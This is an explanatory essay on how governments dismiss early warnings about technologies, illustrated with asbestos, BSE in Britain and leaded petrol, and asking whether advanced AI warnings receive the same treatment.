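# How official bodies dismiss early warnings about new technologies, and whether governments are doing so with advanced AI

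## What it means to close a debate too early

When warned that a new technology may cause harm, governments and regulators sometimes investigate and find nothing wrong. In other cases they say for years that nothing is wrong, then take it back after people have died. Asbestos shows how long this can last. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, wrote in 1898 that asbestos dust was made up of sharp, glass-like particles and injured people when it hung in the air of a room. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001).

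When an authority announces that a warning is unfounded, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it investigated properly or stopped too soon. The same problem now arises with advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers warn that the most capable AI systems could cause very large harm, including loss of human control and extinction, and governments are deciding how much weight to give these warnings. Waiting to see who is right is a poor method when the harm may be irreversible. Outsiders can instead examine how an authority reached its answer, and past cases offer some guidance on what to look for.

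### Closure and decision

*Closure* is an official statement or act that treats a question about a hazard as settled, so that investigation and argument stop. "Official" covers any body that speaks or decides with public authority, such as a government, ministry, regulator, legislative committee or publicly appointed expert panel. Such a body usually closes off an *early warning*, a specific, reasoned claim that a technology may cause harm, made before most people accept that the harm is real.

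Closing a question is different from making a decision, because a regulator can license or ban a product and go on studying it. Britain's Swann Committee, which examined the use of antibiotics in farm animals, concluded in 1969 that it had a sound enough basis for action despite the gaps in its knowledge. That decision did not close the question, which was closed only later. *Twelve late lessons*, the chapter that draws together the European Environment Agency's 2001 study, reports that experts grew overconfident that the practice was safe, the recommendations lost their force, and nobody followed up the committee's concerns about antibiotic resistance until the 1990s.

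The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has to set an interest rate, and when it does, its reports detail individual members' contrasting recommendations and explain why they differ. Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, pointed to this example in *Keep it complex* (2010) and asked why scientific advice so rarely works this way.

The opposite failure is to keep a question open to avoid deciding it. In the United States, a Supreme Court decision on benzene, a solvent that damages bone marrow, required regulators to gather layer upon layer of information before they could reduce the risk. The European Environment Agency calls this "paralysis by analysis". Officials who leave a question open are therefore not necessarily acting well, and closure is not always bad. Stirling, in *Towards a more convivial politics of science* (2019), described closure as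 how things get done in everyday government. He objects to pressure for closure that is hidden and undiscussed.

The most familiar way to close a debate is for a minister to reassure the public. An official body can also reject a warning in a report. In 1854, Britain's General Board of Health considered the physician John Snow's theory that contaminated water spread cholera and wrote, "we see no reason to adopt this belief". A government can also dissolve the committee investigating the subject, withdraw its funding, or forbid government employees to discuss it. In the 1930s, critical scientists in the agency that oversaw the Californian sardine fishery lost their jobs.

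Debates can also close early in ways that are easier to miss. From 1906 onwards, people conceded that asbestos had made workers ill but said the disease was unlikely to recur under better conditions. It then took decades to show that each small improvement was inadequate. A debate can also close without any announcement. Before other scientists confirmed the Antarctic "ozone hole" in 1985, a satellite programme monitoring the ozone layer had detected major depletion, but its analysts had set the readings aside as suspect.

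### What makes closure premature

Closure is *premature* when it goes beyond the evidence available at the time, whatever anyone learns later. A *reversal* is a later official act or statement that contradicts the closure. It does not by itself prove that the earlier statement was negligent. Before 1974, scientists did not suspect that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers valued for being inert, could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. An official who called CFCs safe in 1960 was wrong but had not closed the debate prematurely. After the journal *Nature* published the chemical mechanism in 1974, anyone who repeated that reassurance had a specific warning to answer. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1977, several years before most of Europe.

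A debate can be closed too early even if the official conclusion is never reversed. Suppose a ministry declares a chemical harmless without testing it, and the chemical turns out to be harmless. The ministry was right by luck, and its decision was as premature as it would have been if people had died.

"Available" should cover more than what a ministry has on file, since otherwise the ministry could excuse itself by collecting little information. The European Environment Agency distinguishes "societal ignorance", where nobody has the relevant knowledge, from "institutional ignorance", where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. It found institutional ignorance in most of its cases. What a journal has published, or what workers in the industry could have told an inspector, should therefore count as available. It seems fair to include what a modest study would have shown, if the body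 knew the study was needed and never asked for it.

One way to avoid hindsight is to compare an authority with another that had the same evidence at the same time. Norway accepted in 1976 that research had identified both the seriousness of acid pollution and its cause, sulphur emissions. Britain acknowledged the causal link in 1985. A government could therefore reach the right conclusion on the evidence of 1976. This does not quite show that Britain was unreasonable, because Scandinavia seemed to be suffering the damage while Britain would have paid to prevent it, and each side had a reason to read the evidence as it did.

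### Four outcomes and the precautionary principle

A warning may be true or false, and officials may heed it or dismiss it. The four combinations carry very different costs.

When officials heed a true warning, they bear the burden of the precaution but avoid the harm. This happened in one London parish in 1854, when the authorities acted on Snow's cholera theory regardless of the General Board of Health's view. About 500 people died there in ten days. Snow found that nearly all of the 83 victims he looked into had drunk from the Broad Street pump, and on 7 September he recommended disabling it. The authorities removed the handle the next day. The outbreak was already declining, so this probably did less to end it than legend suggests. Robert Koch would not identify the bacterium for another thirty years, but the reasoning was sound, because if Snow was wrong, some residents would just have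 to walk further for water.

When officials dismiss a true warning, the full harm occurs, often years later. The 2001 study projected that past exposure to asbestos would cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

A *false alarm* is a warning that leads to restrictions and later proves unfounded. The harm is mostly economic, though American measures against swine flu in 1976 caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. Dismissing a false warning does the least harm. But officials who dismiss one without investigating it learn that investigating is unnecessary.

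Officials have to decide before anyone knows which of these outcomes will occur. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, who edited the 2001 study, write that the costs of prevention are tangible, come soon and fall on particular people or groups, whereas the costs of inaction are vaguer, come later and are spread across many people. An official who weighs only the costs that are easy to see will lean towards dismissing the warning.

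The *precautionary principle* is meant to correct that tendency. It holds that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to put off protective measures. German scientists and policy-makers developed it in the 1970s in response to dying forests, and governments adopted a version in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. The Rio version covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and only cost-effective measures. Participants at a 1990 North Sea conference had gone further, undertaking to act on certain persistent and toxic substances even without scientific evidence of a causal link. The European Union's 2000 wording requires "reasonable grounds for concern". Stirling, who defends the principle, grants that it is ambiguous as a decision rule, since someone still has to decide what counts as serious, irreversible or cost-effective.

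Whether a debate has closed too early depends largely on who has to prove what. Under Sweden's 1973 chemicals law, regulators could act on a scientific suspicion of risk, while manufacturers had to show safety beyond reasonable doubt. Most official reassurances rest on a lower standard of proof for safety, and officials seldom state what it is.

The precautionary principle covers when a body may act, but it sets no point at which the body may stop looking at evidence, even after a ban. The European Environment Agency says it is "in no way precautionary" to keep a restriction when research shows the concern behind it to be unfounded. A government that bans a technology and then refuses to hear evidence in its favour has also closed the debate too early.

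### The Late Lessons studies

The European Environment Agency has published the largest collection of such histories, in two volumes. The 2001 volume has 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene, CFCs, fisheries and BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people. The editors asked each author the same questions: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did or failed to do, what that cost and whom it benefited, and what might help future decisions. They wanted conclusions that fitted "the spirit of the times" and did not depend on hindsight, and they drew twelve lessons from the answers. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added peer-reviewed chapters on leaded petrol, Minamata disease (mercury poisoning in Japan), nuclear accidents and newer technologies. BBC News counted 20 case studies in the second volume (*Earlier action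 can cut EU's environmental risks*).

Several of the twelve lessons concern institutions more than science. One is to fund long-term monitoring and research into early warnings. Officials had tended to assume that evidence of harm from a product would emerge on its own in time. Nobody systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers, although experts had recommended mortality studies between 1898 and the 1920s and the techniques existed. Another lesson is to keep regulators independent of the interests they regulate, especially for information, because risk assessment often relies on data that the product's maker generates and owns. A third is to remove institutional obstacles to learning. These include short electoral and business cycles, ministries that do not share information, and the risk to an agency's credibility if it withdraws a reassurance it has already given.

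The collection has two weaknesses as evidence. Most contributors had taken part in the events they described; Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, discovered the ozone hole. The agency acknowledged this and chose them for their knowledge, but they were hardly neutral about who had been right. More seriously, the harm proved real in all 14 cases in the first volume. The editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, but no suitable one emerged. The second volume has a chapter on false alarms, which found few genuine ones. A set of disasters can show what went wrong in them, but not how often officials behaved the same way when their reassurances were correct.

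### Opening up and closing down

Stirling's work supplies the theory that the histories lack. Stirling (2008), in *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, distinguished appraisal, which is gathering knowledge to inform a choice, from commitment, which is making the choice. *Empowering Designs* (Stirling, Leach and colleagues, 2007) describes two ways an appraisal can advise the people who must commit. It can close down by giving "unitary and prescriptive" advice, which recommends one course with little explanation of the assumptions that make it look best. Or it can open up by giving "plural and conditional" advice, which sets out which course looks best under which assumptions and why reasonable experts disagree.

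How widely a body consults is separate from whether it closes a debate too early. In 2001 a citizens' jury in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh heard 13 witnesses on the future of farming and rejected the state government's plan. Most of the 19 jurors came from marginalised communities, and Stirling and colleagues credit the jury with opening the debate to people who had been excluded from it. They also fault its format, because a process that aims at a single verdict leaves out dissent.

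Why should a single verdict mislead? Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, answers by sorting incomplete knowledge into four conditions:

- *Risk*: the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known with confidence.
- *Uncertainty*: the outcomes are known, but there is no firm basis for the probabilities.
- *Ambiguity*: people disagree about what counts as harm, or about which question to ask.
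- *Ignorance*: some of the outcomes have not occurred to anyone.

Closing down typically means treating a problem of uncertainty, ambiguity or ignorance as if it were one of risk, and reporting a number. In the 2010 article, Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Their results differed by many orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Yet many of the studies gave tiny margins of error or none, so a minister who read only one of them would have thought the matter settled.

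This diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy. Stirling admits that examples of plural advice in practice are few and sporadic, and some of the evidence in its favour comes from exercises he took part in. Calls to open up debate can also serve the wrong people. As Stirling notes, the tobacco and fossil fuel industries stressed spurious uncertainties once the science had turned against them. Stirling was also an editor of the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, and an earlier project of his provided the initial framing for its twelve lessons, so agreement between the histories and his theory is not independent confirmation.

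### Six signs of premature closure

From these studies, and from the public inquiries that followed several of the disasters, it is possible to draw six warning signs.

1. **Reassurance beyond the advice.** Officials tell the public something more confident than their own experts told them.
2. **"No evidence" from a weak search.** The body reports no evidence of harm when nobody has looked in a way that could have found it.
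3. **No arrangement for reopening.** The body names no date, finding or procedure that would bring the question back.
4. **The inquiry ended.** The body disbands the investigators or stops their money while the question is still unanswered.
5. **The messengers discredited.** Officials attack the motives or competence of those who give the warning and leave the warning itself unanswered.
6. **A judge dependent on those it judges.** The body relies on the makers or promoters of the technology for its data, staff, income or standing.

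This list of six signs is drawn from inquiries and case studies, and nobody has tested whether it picks out bad verdicts. A test would need a large sample of official verdicts, including the many correct ones that are now forgotten. Some signs are flaws in reasoning, such as saying there is "no evidence" after a search too weak to find any. Others are not, since a regulator that lacks independence may still reason well, and a scientist whom officials have smeared may still be mistaken. A body that shows none of the signs can also be badly wrong, as were those who vouched for CFCs in good faith before 1974.

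## Comparing the public reassurance with the advice behind it: BSE in Britain

An official can overstate expert advice without saying anything false, so readers can't spot the problem from the official's statement alone. To check, one can build a dated record whose three columns list what people in or outside government already knew, the advisers' own words with all their qualifications, and what ministers and officials told the public. Each row contains only what existed on its date, to exclude anything learned later. A row shows the sign "reassurance beyond the advice" if the public statement is more confident than the advisers were.

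Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a good case for practising this comparison, because the government published its experts' main report at the time and a public inquiry later opened the files. BSE destroys the brains of cattle, but an infected animal usually looks healthy for about five years. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which is fatal, but nobody knew this in the 1980s. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food led the response, advised first by a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, and from 1990 by the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC).

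| Date | Known at the time | Advisers' view | Public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 1989 | Cattle caught BSE from feed and could carry it for years without symptoms | Effects on human health "most unlikely", but "extremely serious" if that was wrong | March: "most unlikely", but "serious" if wrong. April: "most unlikely" |
| June 1989 | Infected cattle without symptoms were still entering the food supply | Keep certain offal out of baby food | Ministers announce a ban on certain offal for everyone, as "extreme prudence" |
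| May 1990 | A cat had developed a similar disease | No scientific reason to avoid British beef | Everyone can eat beef safely |
| December 1995 | Inspectors had found spinal cord on carcasses passed as fit to eat | Stop recovering meat from cattle backbones | "No conceivable risk" |
| March 1996 | Ten younger people had an unusual form of CJD | Exposure to BSE is the most likely explanation | The same, on the same day |

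### What the advisers wrote

Pathologists at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory recognised BSE as a new disease in November 1986. The damaged brains of affected cattle resembled those of sheep with scrapie, a related disease. In December the laboratory's head of pathology wrote a memo about the finding and marked it confidential, because the disease could hurt exports and might have implications for people. For the first half of 1987 the agriculture ministry restricted what its vets could tell outsiders. The first scientific description appeared that October.

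By the end of 1987 the ministry's epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, had traced the disease to meat-and-bone meal, a protein feed made partly from cattle carcasses. The government banned feeding such protein to cattle and sheep from 18 July 1988.

People inside government understood how little they knew. The European Environment Agency's chapter on BSE, by Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, quotes an early assessment that there was no evidence of human infection, "but we cannot say there is no risk". The official who wrote the assessment thought the government had to face the possibility that the disease would cross to another species. According to the chapter, ministers still had a wide range of options at this stage, and the most precautionary ones were also the most expensive.

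None of the four members of Southwood's working party specialised in this family of diseases. Southwood (1989), in *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, dated 3 February, told ministers that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that the implications would be "extremely serious" if that assessment was wrong.

Ministers needed both parts of the advice, because one covered the probability of harm and the other its severity. "Most unlikely" describes a one-in-a-hundred chance of either an upset stomach or a fatal epidemic, but the epidemic calls for far more precaution.

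The working party was optimistic largely because British sheep had carried scrapie for more than 200 years with no evidence that people caught it. This was reassuring only if BSE behaved like scrapie. The group also forecast a total of 17,000 to 20,000 cattle cases, but the ministry had confirmed more than 20,000 by the end of 1990, and the epidemic was still growing. The error was a reason to check the rest of the advice, even though it did not prove that people were at risk.

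### How ministers repeated it

The first public statement after the working party's report reached ministers came on 16 February 1989, when Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, told the Commons that there was no evidence that the disease could pass to humans (Hansard, 1989). He added that he had just received the report and would publish it soon. His statement was true, but it did not mention that the disease might still pass to humans, the possibility that had led the government to commission the report.

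On 10 March the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, conveyed the advice much better. Hansard records that he told the Commons the risk appeared remote, but the implications would be "serious" if the working party had got it wrong. The government gave the Lords a near-identical answer. The working party's word "extremely" was missing, perhaps only through careless summarising. Readers of either answer would still have learned that the experts might be mistaken and that a mistake would matter.

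On 4 April Thompson left out the warning completely. Ron Davies, a Labour MP, asked whether the ministry had assessed the hazard to people of eating products from cattle that were incubating BSE but not yet showing symptoms. Thompson's whole reply, in Hansard, was that the Southwood report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health.

This omission was worse than it looks because Davies had asked about exactly the animals that the existing precaution missed. Since August 1988 the government had been destroying visibly ill cattle, but those in the long incubation period still went to slaughter as normal. Thompson answered with a general conclusion about the disease. In his defence, the full report was public by then and written answers are short, but the missing warning would have taken only one sentence.

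### The offal ban and its enforcement

The ministry did act soon afterwards on cattle that were infected but not yet ill. On 13 June 1989 it announced that slaughterhouses would have to keep the brain, spinal cord and several other organs, which carry most of the infection, out of human food, whether or not the animal looked ill. The ban took effect in England and Wales on 13 November. It went further than the working party's recommendation on offal, which covered only baby food, and it probably prevented more human infections than anything else the government did.

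Ministers understated how much the ban mattered. On 13 June, according to Hansard, MacGregor reminded MPs that the working party regarded the risk to humans as remote, then introduced the government's further action as "a matter of extreme prudence". A slaughterhouse worker who heard this could reasonably conclude that the ban was mostly for show. Yet the ban would only work if workers removed the whole spinal cord from every carcass and inspectors checked that they had.

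Many slaughterhouses did not remove all of the spinal cord. On unannounced visits in 1995, government vets found pieces of it on carcasses that inspectors had already passed as fit to eat. Any cord left behind could reach consumers, because some processors used machines to strip the remaining meat from backbones and the resulting paste went into cheap meat products. The government stopped this use of cattle backbones in December 1995.

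The controls on animal feed also had gaps. Mills made cattle feed on the same equipment as pig and poultry feed, which could still contain cattle protein. Experiments later showed that a gram of infected brain was enough to infect a cow. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the 1988 feed ban developed BSE.

The BSE Inquiry (2000), chaired by the judge Lord Phillips, linked the reassurance to the poor enforcement. It found that many people were less rigorous in carrying out the measures to protect human health because they believed BSE did not threaten human life. It also found that the government had not communicated the possibility of a human risk to the public or to the people enforcing the rules. This second finding is slightly too strong, since MacGregor had mentioned the possibility in a written answer to MPs in March 1989, though few slaughterhouse workers would have read it.

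### The cat

On 10 May 1990 the ministry announced that a Siamese cat in Bristol had died of a spongiform brain disease that vets had never seen in a domestic cat. The obvious possible source was pet food containing infected cattle tissue, though nobody could yet prove it. Even if the cat had caught BSE, that would not show that people could, because susceptibility varies between species. But cats were not known to catch scrapie, so a cat with BSE would make the comparison with scrapie a weaker reason to think people were safe.

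After the cat's diagnosis, the government's public statements became more confident. As some schools took beef off their menus, John Gummer, who had replaced MacGregor as agriculture minister, tried to feed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter in front of cameras. On the same day the Chief Medical Officer, Sir Donald Acheson, announced that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients.

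Acheson's statement is harder to judge than Gummer's stunt because it resembles the advice behind it. Acheson had consulted the experts that day, and by his account they saw no scientific justification for avoiding British beef. That view allowed for a small, unproven risk, but Acheson told the public that beef was safe, which most people take to mean that there is no risk. He also didn't mention that beef was as safe as the experts thought only if slaughterhouses were removing the offal properly, so the announcement gave nobody a reason to check.

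### The announcement of 20 March 1996

By 1995 a surveillance unit in Edinburgh was seeing cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in unusually young patients. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told a television interviewer that there was "no conceivable risk" from beef then on sale. The same month, the government banned the recovery of meat from cattle backbones because the meat could contain spinal cord.

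On 20 March 1996 Dorrell told the Commons that the unit had identified ten cases of a previously unrecognised form of the disease, all in people under 42. SEAC had found no direct evidence of a link to BSE, but without a credible alternative it considered exposure to BSE before the offal ban the most likely explanation. Dorrell passed on this conclusion with its qualifications, but it contradicted what the public had heard for seven years. Within days the European Union banned exports of British beef.

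The disease has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom. Farmers had lost more than 170,000 cattle to BSE by 2000, and the government had more than four million others slaughtered as a precaution. Consultants working for the government estimated that the British economy lost between £740 million and £980 million in the first year after the announcement. Taxpayers eventually paid several billion pounds.

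Not all of this can be blamed on what ministers said. Much of the human exposure probably happened before the offal ban, and some before anyone had identified the disease. A more candid minister in April 1989 could not have undone that. The strongest case against the reassurance concerns the years after November 1989, when officials had a good precaution but gave people little reason to take it seriously. But Southwood wrote in *Too secret...too late* that one may never be certain whether a single death resulted from the failure to apply the rules rigorously after 1989.

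### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

In October 2000 the agriculture minister presented the inquiry's report to the Commons. According to Hansard (2000), it ran to 16 volumes and some 4,000 pages, and the inquiry's remit was to judge the response by what was known at the time. Its criticisms should therefore not rest on hindsight alone.

The BSE Inquiry was less critical of the government than many people expected. It found that most of those responsible for the response up to March 1996 "emerge with credit". Ministers had taken sensible measures, though not always in time, and had sought and followed independent scientific advice, sometimes when they could have decided faster without it. The inquiry also found that scientists had identified vCJD, and its probable link to BSE, as early as they reasonably could.

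The Phillips inquiry concluded that the "Government did not lie to the public about BSE." Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. But the inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake and said that the public felt betrayed in March 1996. It found a "consuming fear" of provoking an irrational public scare among advisers and medical officers as well as ministers. It also criticised the secrecy of early 1987 and thought that openness would probably have brought more cases to light sooner.

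These findings are consistent, because someone who sincerely thinks a risk is tiny and expects the public to panic will leave out the worrying half of the advice and see nothing wrong with doing so.

### A harsher reading

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone are more critical of the ministry. They stress that it had to promote farming and the food industry while also protecting consumers, and they argue that it put the industry's interests first. In their account, ministers presented choices about cost and acceptable risk as scientific conclusions. If they are right, "we followed the advice" is a weak defence, because the ministry had influenced what its advisers felt able to recommend.

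Southwood later gave some evidence for this. He told the journalist Fred Pearce that the working party had seen a general ban on cattle offal as a "no-goer" because the ministry already thought the group's proposals revolutionary. If so, the advice was already milder than the advisers' real opinion before any minister summarised it. Southwood also accused the ministry of taking a "soft" line with industry and interpreting scientific advice too optimistically.

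The BSE Inquiry rejected the central charge, finding that the ministry had no policy of favouring agricultural producers to the detriment of the consumer. The inquiry had far better access to files and witnesses than outside academics had. The early feed ban also counts in the ministry's favour, since according to Hansard, MacGregor imposed it before receiving any recommendation from the working party. Still, a department can favour an industry through habit and daily contact without having a policy of doing so, and the inquiry's finding does not exclude that. The harsher reading seems more persuasive about the first years, when the government was deciding how much to ask of farmers and slaughterhouses, than as a general account of everyone's motives.

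Thompson's reply of April 1989 was more confident than the advice behind it, regardless of whether he was protecting farmers, avoiding a panic or just keeping the answer short. The three-column comparison therefore does not require settling this dispute.

### Why the warning disappears

A caveat can disappear without anyone deciding to suppress it. An expert panel writes dozens of pages, an official condenses them into a paragraph for the minister, the minister gives Parliament a sentence or two, and a newspaper prints a headline. At each step someone cuts what seems least useful, which for a minister trying to calm the public is the part about what happens if the experts are wrong. The next speaker often works from the last summary instead of the original report. The Phillips report observed that people came to cite Southwood's provisional opinion as though it were scientific proof that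 the risk was remote.

Officials were right to worry that journalists might quote "extremely serious" and drop "most unlikely", which would have frightened people more than the evidence warranted. But officials left out the warning themselves, so when it came out anyway, people had reason to think they had hidden it.

Repetition also makes a reassurance harder to correct. In April 1989 Thompson could easily have restored the missing sentence. A minister who tried to do so in 1991 would have had to explain why the Chief Medical Officer had told hospital patients that beef was safe and why Gummer had offered it to a child. Newspapers would have reported a retreat, and farmers would have lost sales. Officials in that position tend to wait for strong evidence of harm before they change the message, even though the original advice already justified a more careful one.

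### Recognising the sign in a new case

To apply this to another technology, compare the advisers' words with the public statement on four points:

- How likely is the harm?
- How bad would it be if the advisers are wrong?
- What does the reassurance depend on, such as a safety rule that people actually follow?
- Which products, people or circumstances does it cover?

A public statement shows the sign if it is clearly more confident than the advice on any of these points. One loose answer from a junior minister is weak evidence, since everyone simplifies. The evidence is strong when senior people repeat the more confident claim, or when they keep making it after new findings have weakened the basis for the advice, as happened after a cat was found to have a BSE-like disease.

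A minister who accurately reports advice that is confident but wrong has not overstated it, although the advice may have other faults. Taking more precautions than the experts recommended, as happened with the offal ban, does not count as overstating the advice either. If the government has not published the advice, outsiders cannot make the comparison. They should leave the column for the advice blank and ask for the document, because secrecy is a reason for suspicion but does not show what the advisers wrote.

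Putting the advice in plain language does not count as dismissing a warning either, as long as the caveat is kept. In May 1990 a minister could have said, "Our advisers think it very unlikely that people can catch this disease from beef. They could be wrong, and if they are, people will die. So slaughterhouses must remove the brain and spinal cord from every animal, and we will check that they do."

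## Testing the claim of "no evidence of harm": leaded petrol

A minister can repeat expert advice word for word and still mislead people if the experts had little evidence. "There is no evidence of harm" may mean that competent people searched hard and found nothing. It may also mean that nobody searched, or that the search would have missed the harm. The statement is true in all three cases, so readers learn little from it until they know what search was done.

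The next step is to find that search and work out what it could have detected. This means asking whom the investigators examined and for how long, what they counted as harm, and how common the harm could have been without a single case turning up. An official shows the sign "'no evidence' from a weak search" when they cite a lack of evidence from a search that could easily have missed the harm critics had warned about. The same questions apply when testers find nothing dangerous in an AI system.

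Leaded petrol is a good case to practise on because in the 1920s the US government published both the argument over its safety and the data from the main study.

### The factory deaths of 1924

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to a gallon of petrol stopped engines "knocking", a fault that kept manufacturers from building more efficient engines. The fuel went on sale as "Ethyl" in February 1923, and the next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a joint company to sell it.

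In October 1924 workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent. Five died within a week. Others had died at two more factories. Counts differ, but Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, put the total at 11 to 15 by the following May. The deaths showed that the concentrated additive was deadly, but not whether petrol containing about one part in 1,300, or the lead from exhaust pipes, would harm the public.

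The Bureau of Mines, a federal agency that had exposed animals to exhaust fumes, gave the first official answer on 31 October 1924. It called the danger of lead accumulating in the streets "seemingly remote". Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that General Motors had a contractual right to control the results. He adds that scientists including Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the experimenters had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. If so, the experiment did not test the exposure that worried the critics. Hubert Work, the interior secretary, later said that people had accepted the bureau's statement as final when it was "really a progress report".

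### Who had to prove what

On 20 May 1925 Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General and head of the US Public Health Service, brought company representatives, scientists, health officials and trade unionists to Washington for a one-day conference. Their speeches appear in the Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Much of the argument was about the *burden of proof*, meaning which side has to make its case and what happens until it does.

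Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who did research for the Ethyl company, promised that the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said it could not discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, speaking for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and wanted "not fears but facts" to decide the matter. Under this rule, leaded petrol would stay on sale until someone produced evidence of harm.

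Joseph Aub, a Harvard doctor who studied lead, wanted the opposite rule. Cars would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year if refiners put the additive in all American petrol, and he thought somebody should first prove that this was not poisonous. Hamilton warned that lead acts slowly, accumulates in the body and seldom causes striking symptoms. A factory owner could take precautions, she said, but "how are you going to control the whole country?" Henderson calculated that a person spending ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One expert estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning.

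The company's supporters thought experience had already answered these fears. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, reports that Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed some poisonings. In Cincinnati, health officials had asked staff at every filling station whether they knew of anyone made ill by the petrol, and nobody did.

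Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. In Danbury, Connecticut, ordinary doctors had failed to diagnose mercury poisoning in hat-makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, which studied occupational disease, had heard of only 30 medical examinations among the 30,000 to 50,000 people handling the fuel. With so few examinations and such poor diagnosis, one would expect few reports of harm whether or not the petrol was poisoning people.

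The critics also asked for too much. Burnham wanted the fuel off the market until someone had conclusively proved it safe, which no study can do. A Pennsylvania official pointed out that lead paint and storage batteries would fail the same test. A workable rule between these positions would require anyone who wants to sell the product to rule out harm above a stated size, in the people who will be exposed, over a stated period.

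### What the doctors examined

The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts and to have their answer by 1 January 1926 if possible. It resolved, at Burnham's urging, that only public money should pay for the work. The company had suspended sales on 5 May and kept them suspended, though Cumming had no legal power to require this.

The committee had too little time to expose new volunteers and wait for effects, so its doctors examined 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some drivers and garages had used leaded petrol since 1923. They looked for symptoms, measured lead in the men's stools and counted "stippled" red blood cells, whose specks can indicate that the body has absorbed lead. The results appear in the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

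| Men examined | Number | Exposure | Signs of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 36 | Ordinary petrol | 12% had definite stippling |
| Drivers | 77 | Leaded petrol | Almost identical |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 21 | Ordinary petrol | Somewhat more than the drivers |
| Garage and filling-station workers | 57 | Leaded petrol | More again, but no clear symptoms |
| Factory workers | 61 | Heavy lead dust | Over 90% had stippling, and some had symptoms of poisoning |

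The work was careful. Apart from the doctor who took each man's job history, the examiners did not know who had used which fuel. The factory workers served as a check that the methods could detect lead poisoning.

The committee signed its report on 17 January 1926. It found "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded petrol, as long as proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. Two days later a second conference, which Hamilton and Burnham attended, adopted the report unanimously.

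### How much harm could they have missed?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the people exposed to something develop a recognisable illness. The chance of finding no cases among *n* randomly chosen exposed people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than this, a study of *n* people would find at least one case more than 95% of the time. So when a study of *n* people finds no cases, 3/*n* is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate.

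For all 252 people, the bound is 1.2%, or 12,000 cases in every million people exposed. But the calculation should include only the 134 who had used or handled leaded petrol, which raises the bound to 2.2%, or 22,000 in a million. Of the others, 57 had used only ordinary petrol and 61 worked in the lead-dust factories. For the 77 drivers, who resembled the general public most closely, the bound is almost 4%.

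These figures illustrate that the study could not have ruled out poisoning in 2% of leaded petrol's users, but they are not evidence that poisoning was that common. To lower the bound to one person in 10,000, the doctors would have had to examine 30,000 people and find no cases.

Even 2.2% is too reassuring, because the formula works only if the sample resembles everyone who will be exposed. The doctors examined adult men who were well enough to work, but no children and nobody who had already fallen ill and left the job.

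The formula also assumes that any harm has had time to appear. The men had typically been exposed for about two years, and the committee stated that its negative result held only for that long. If an illness took ten years to develop, doctors could have checked even a million drivers after two years, found nothing, calculated a bound of three in a million, and still missed the illness.

Subtle harm is also missed because it produces no identifiable cases. Suppose that exposure lowers everyone's score on an intelligence test by five points. A doctor who meets someone with a score of 97 cannot know that it would have been 102. Finding such a loss requires comparing the averages of large groups. If the committee's doctors had given intelligence tests to the 77 drivers who used leaded petrol and the 36 who did not, the margin of error on the difference between the two averages would have been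 about six points either way.

Nobody had measured how much lead the public would breathe, either. According to Kovarik, a committee member estimated street exposure from a laboratory test by the Ethyl company, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. When independent scientists measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the estimate implied.

The committee knew most of this. It wrote that it had studied few people for a short time, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause chronic disease. It was more careful than Needleman and Gee suggest when they write that it declared the additive safe for general use. People took the weak search as reassurance afterwards, when others dropped the qualifications and nobody continued the research.

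### No plan to look again

A body that has to decide on limited evidence can arrange to revisit the decision later. To do this, it needs to make someone responsible for looking for new evidence, fund that work, set a date for the review, and specify a finding that would change the decision. The sign "no arrangement for reopening" is present when most of these are missing.

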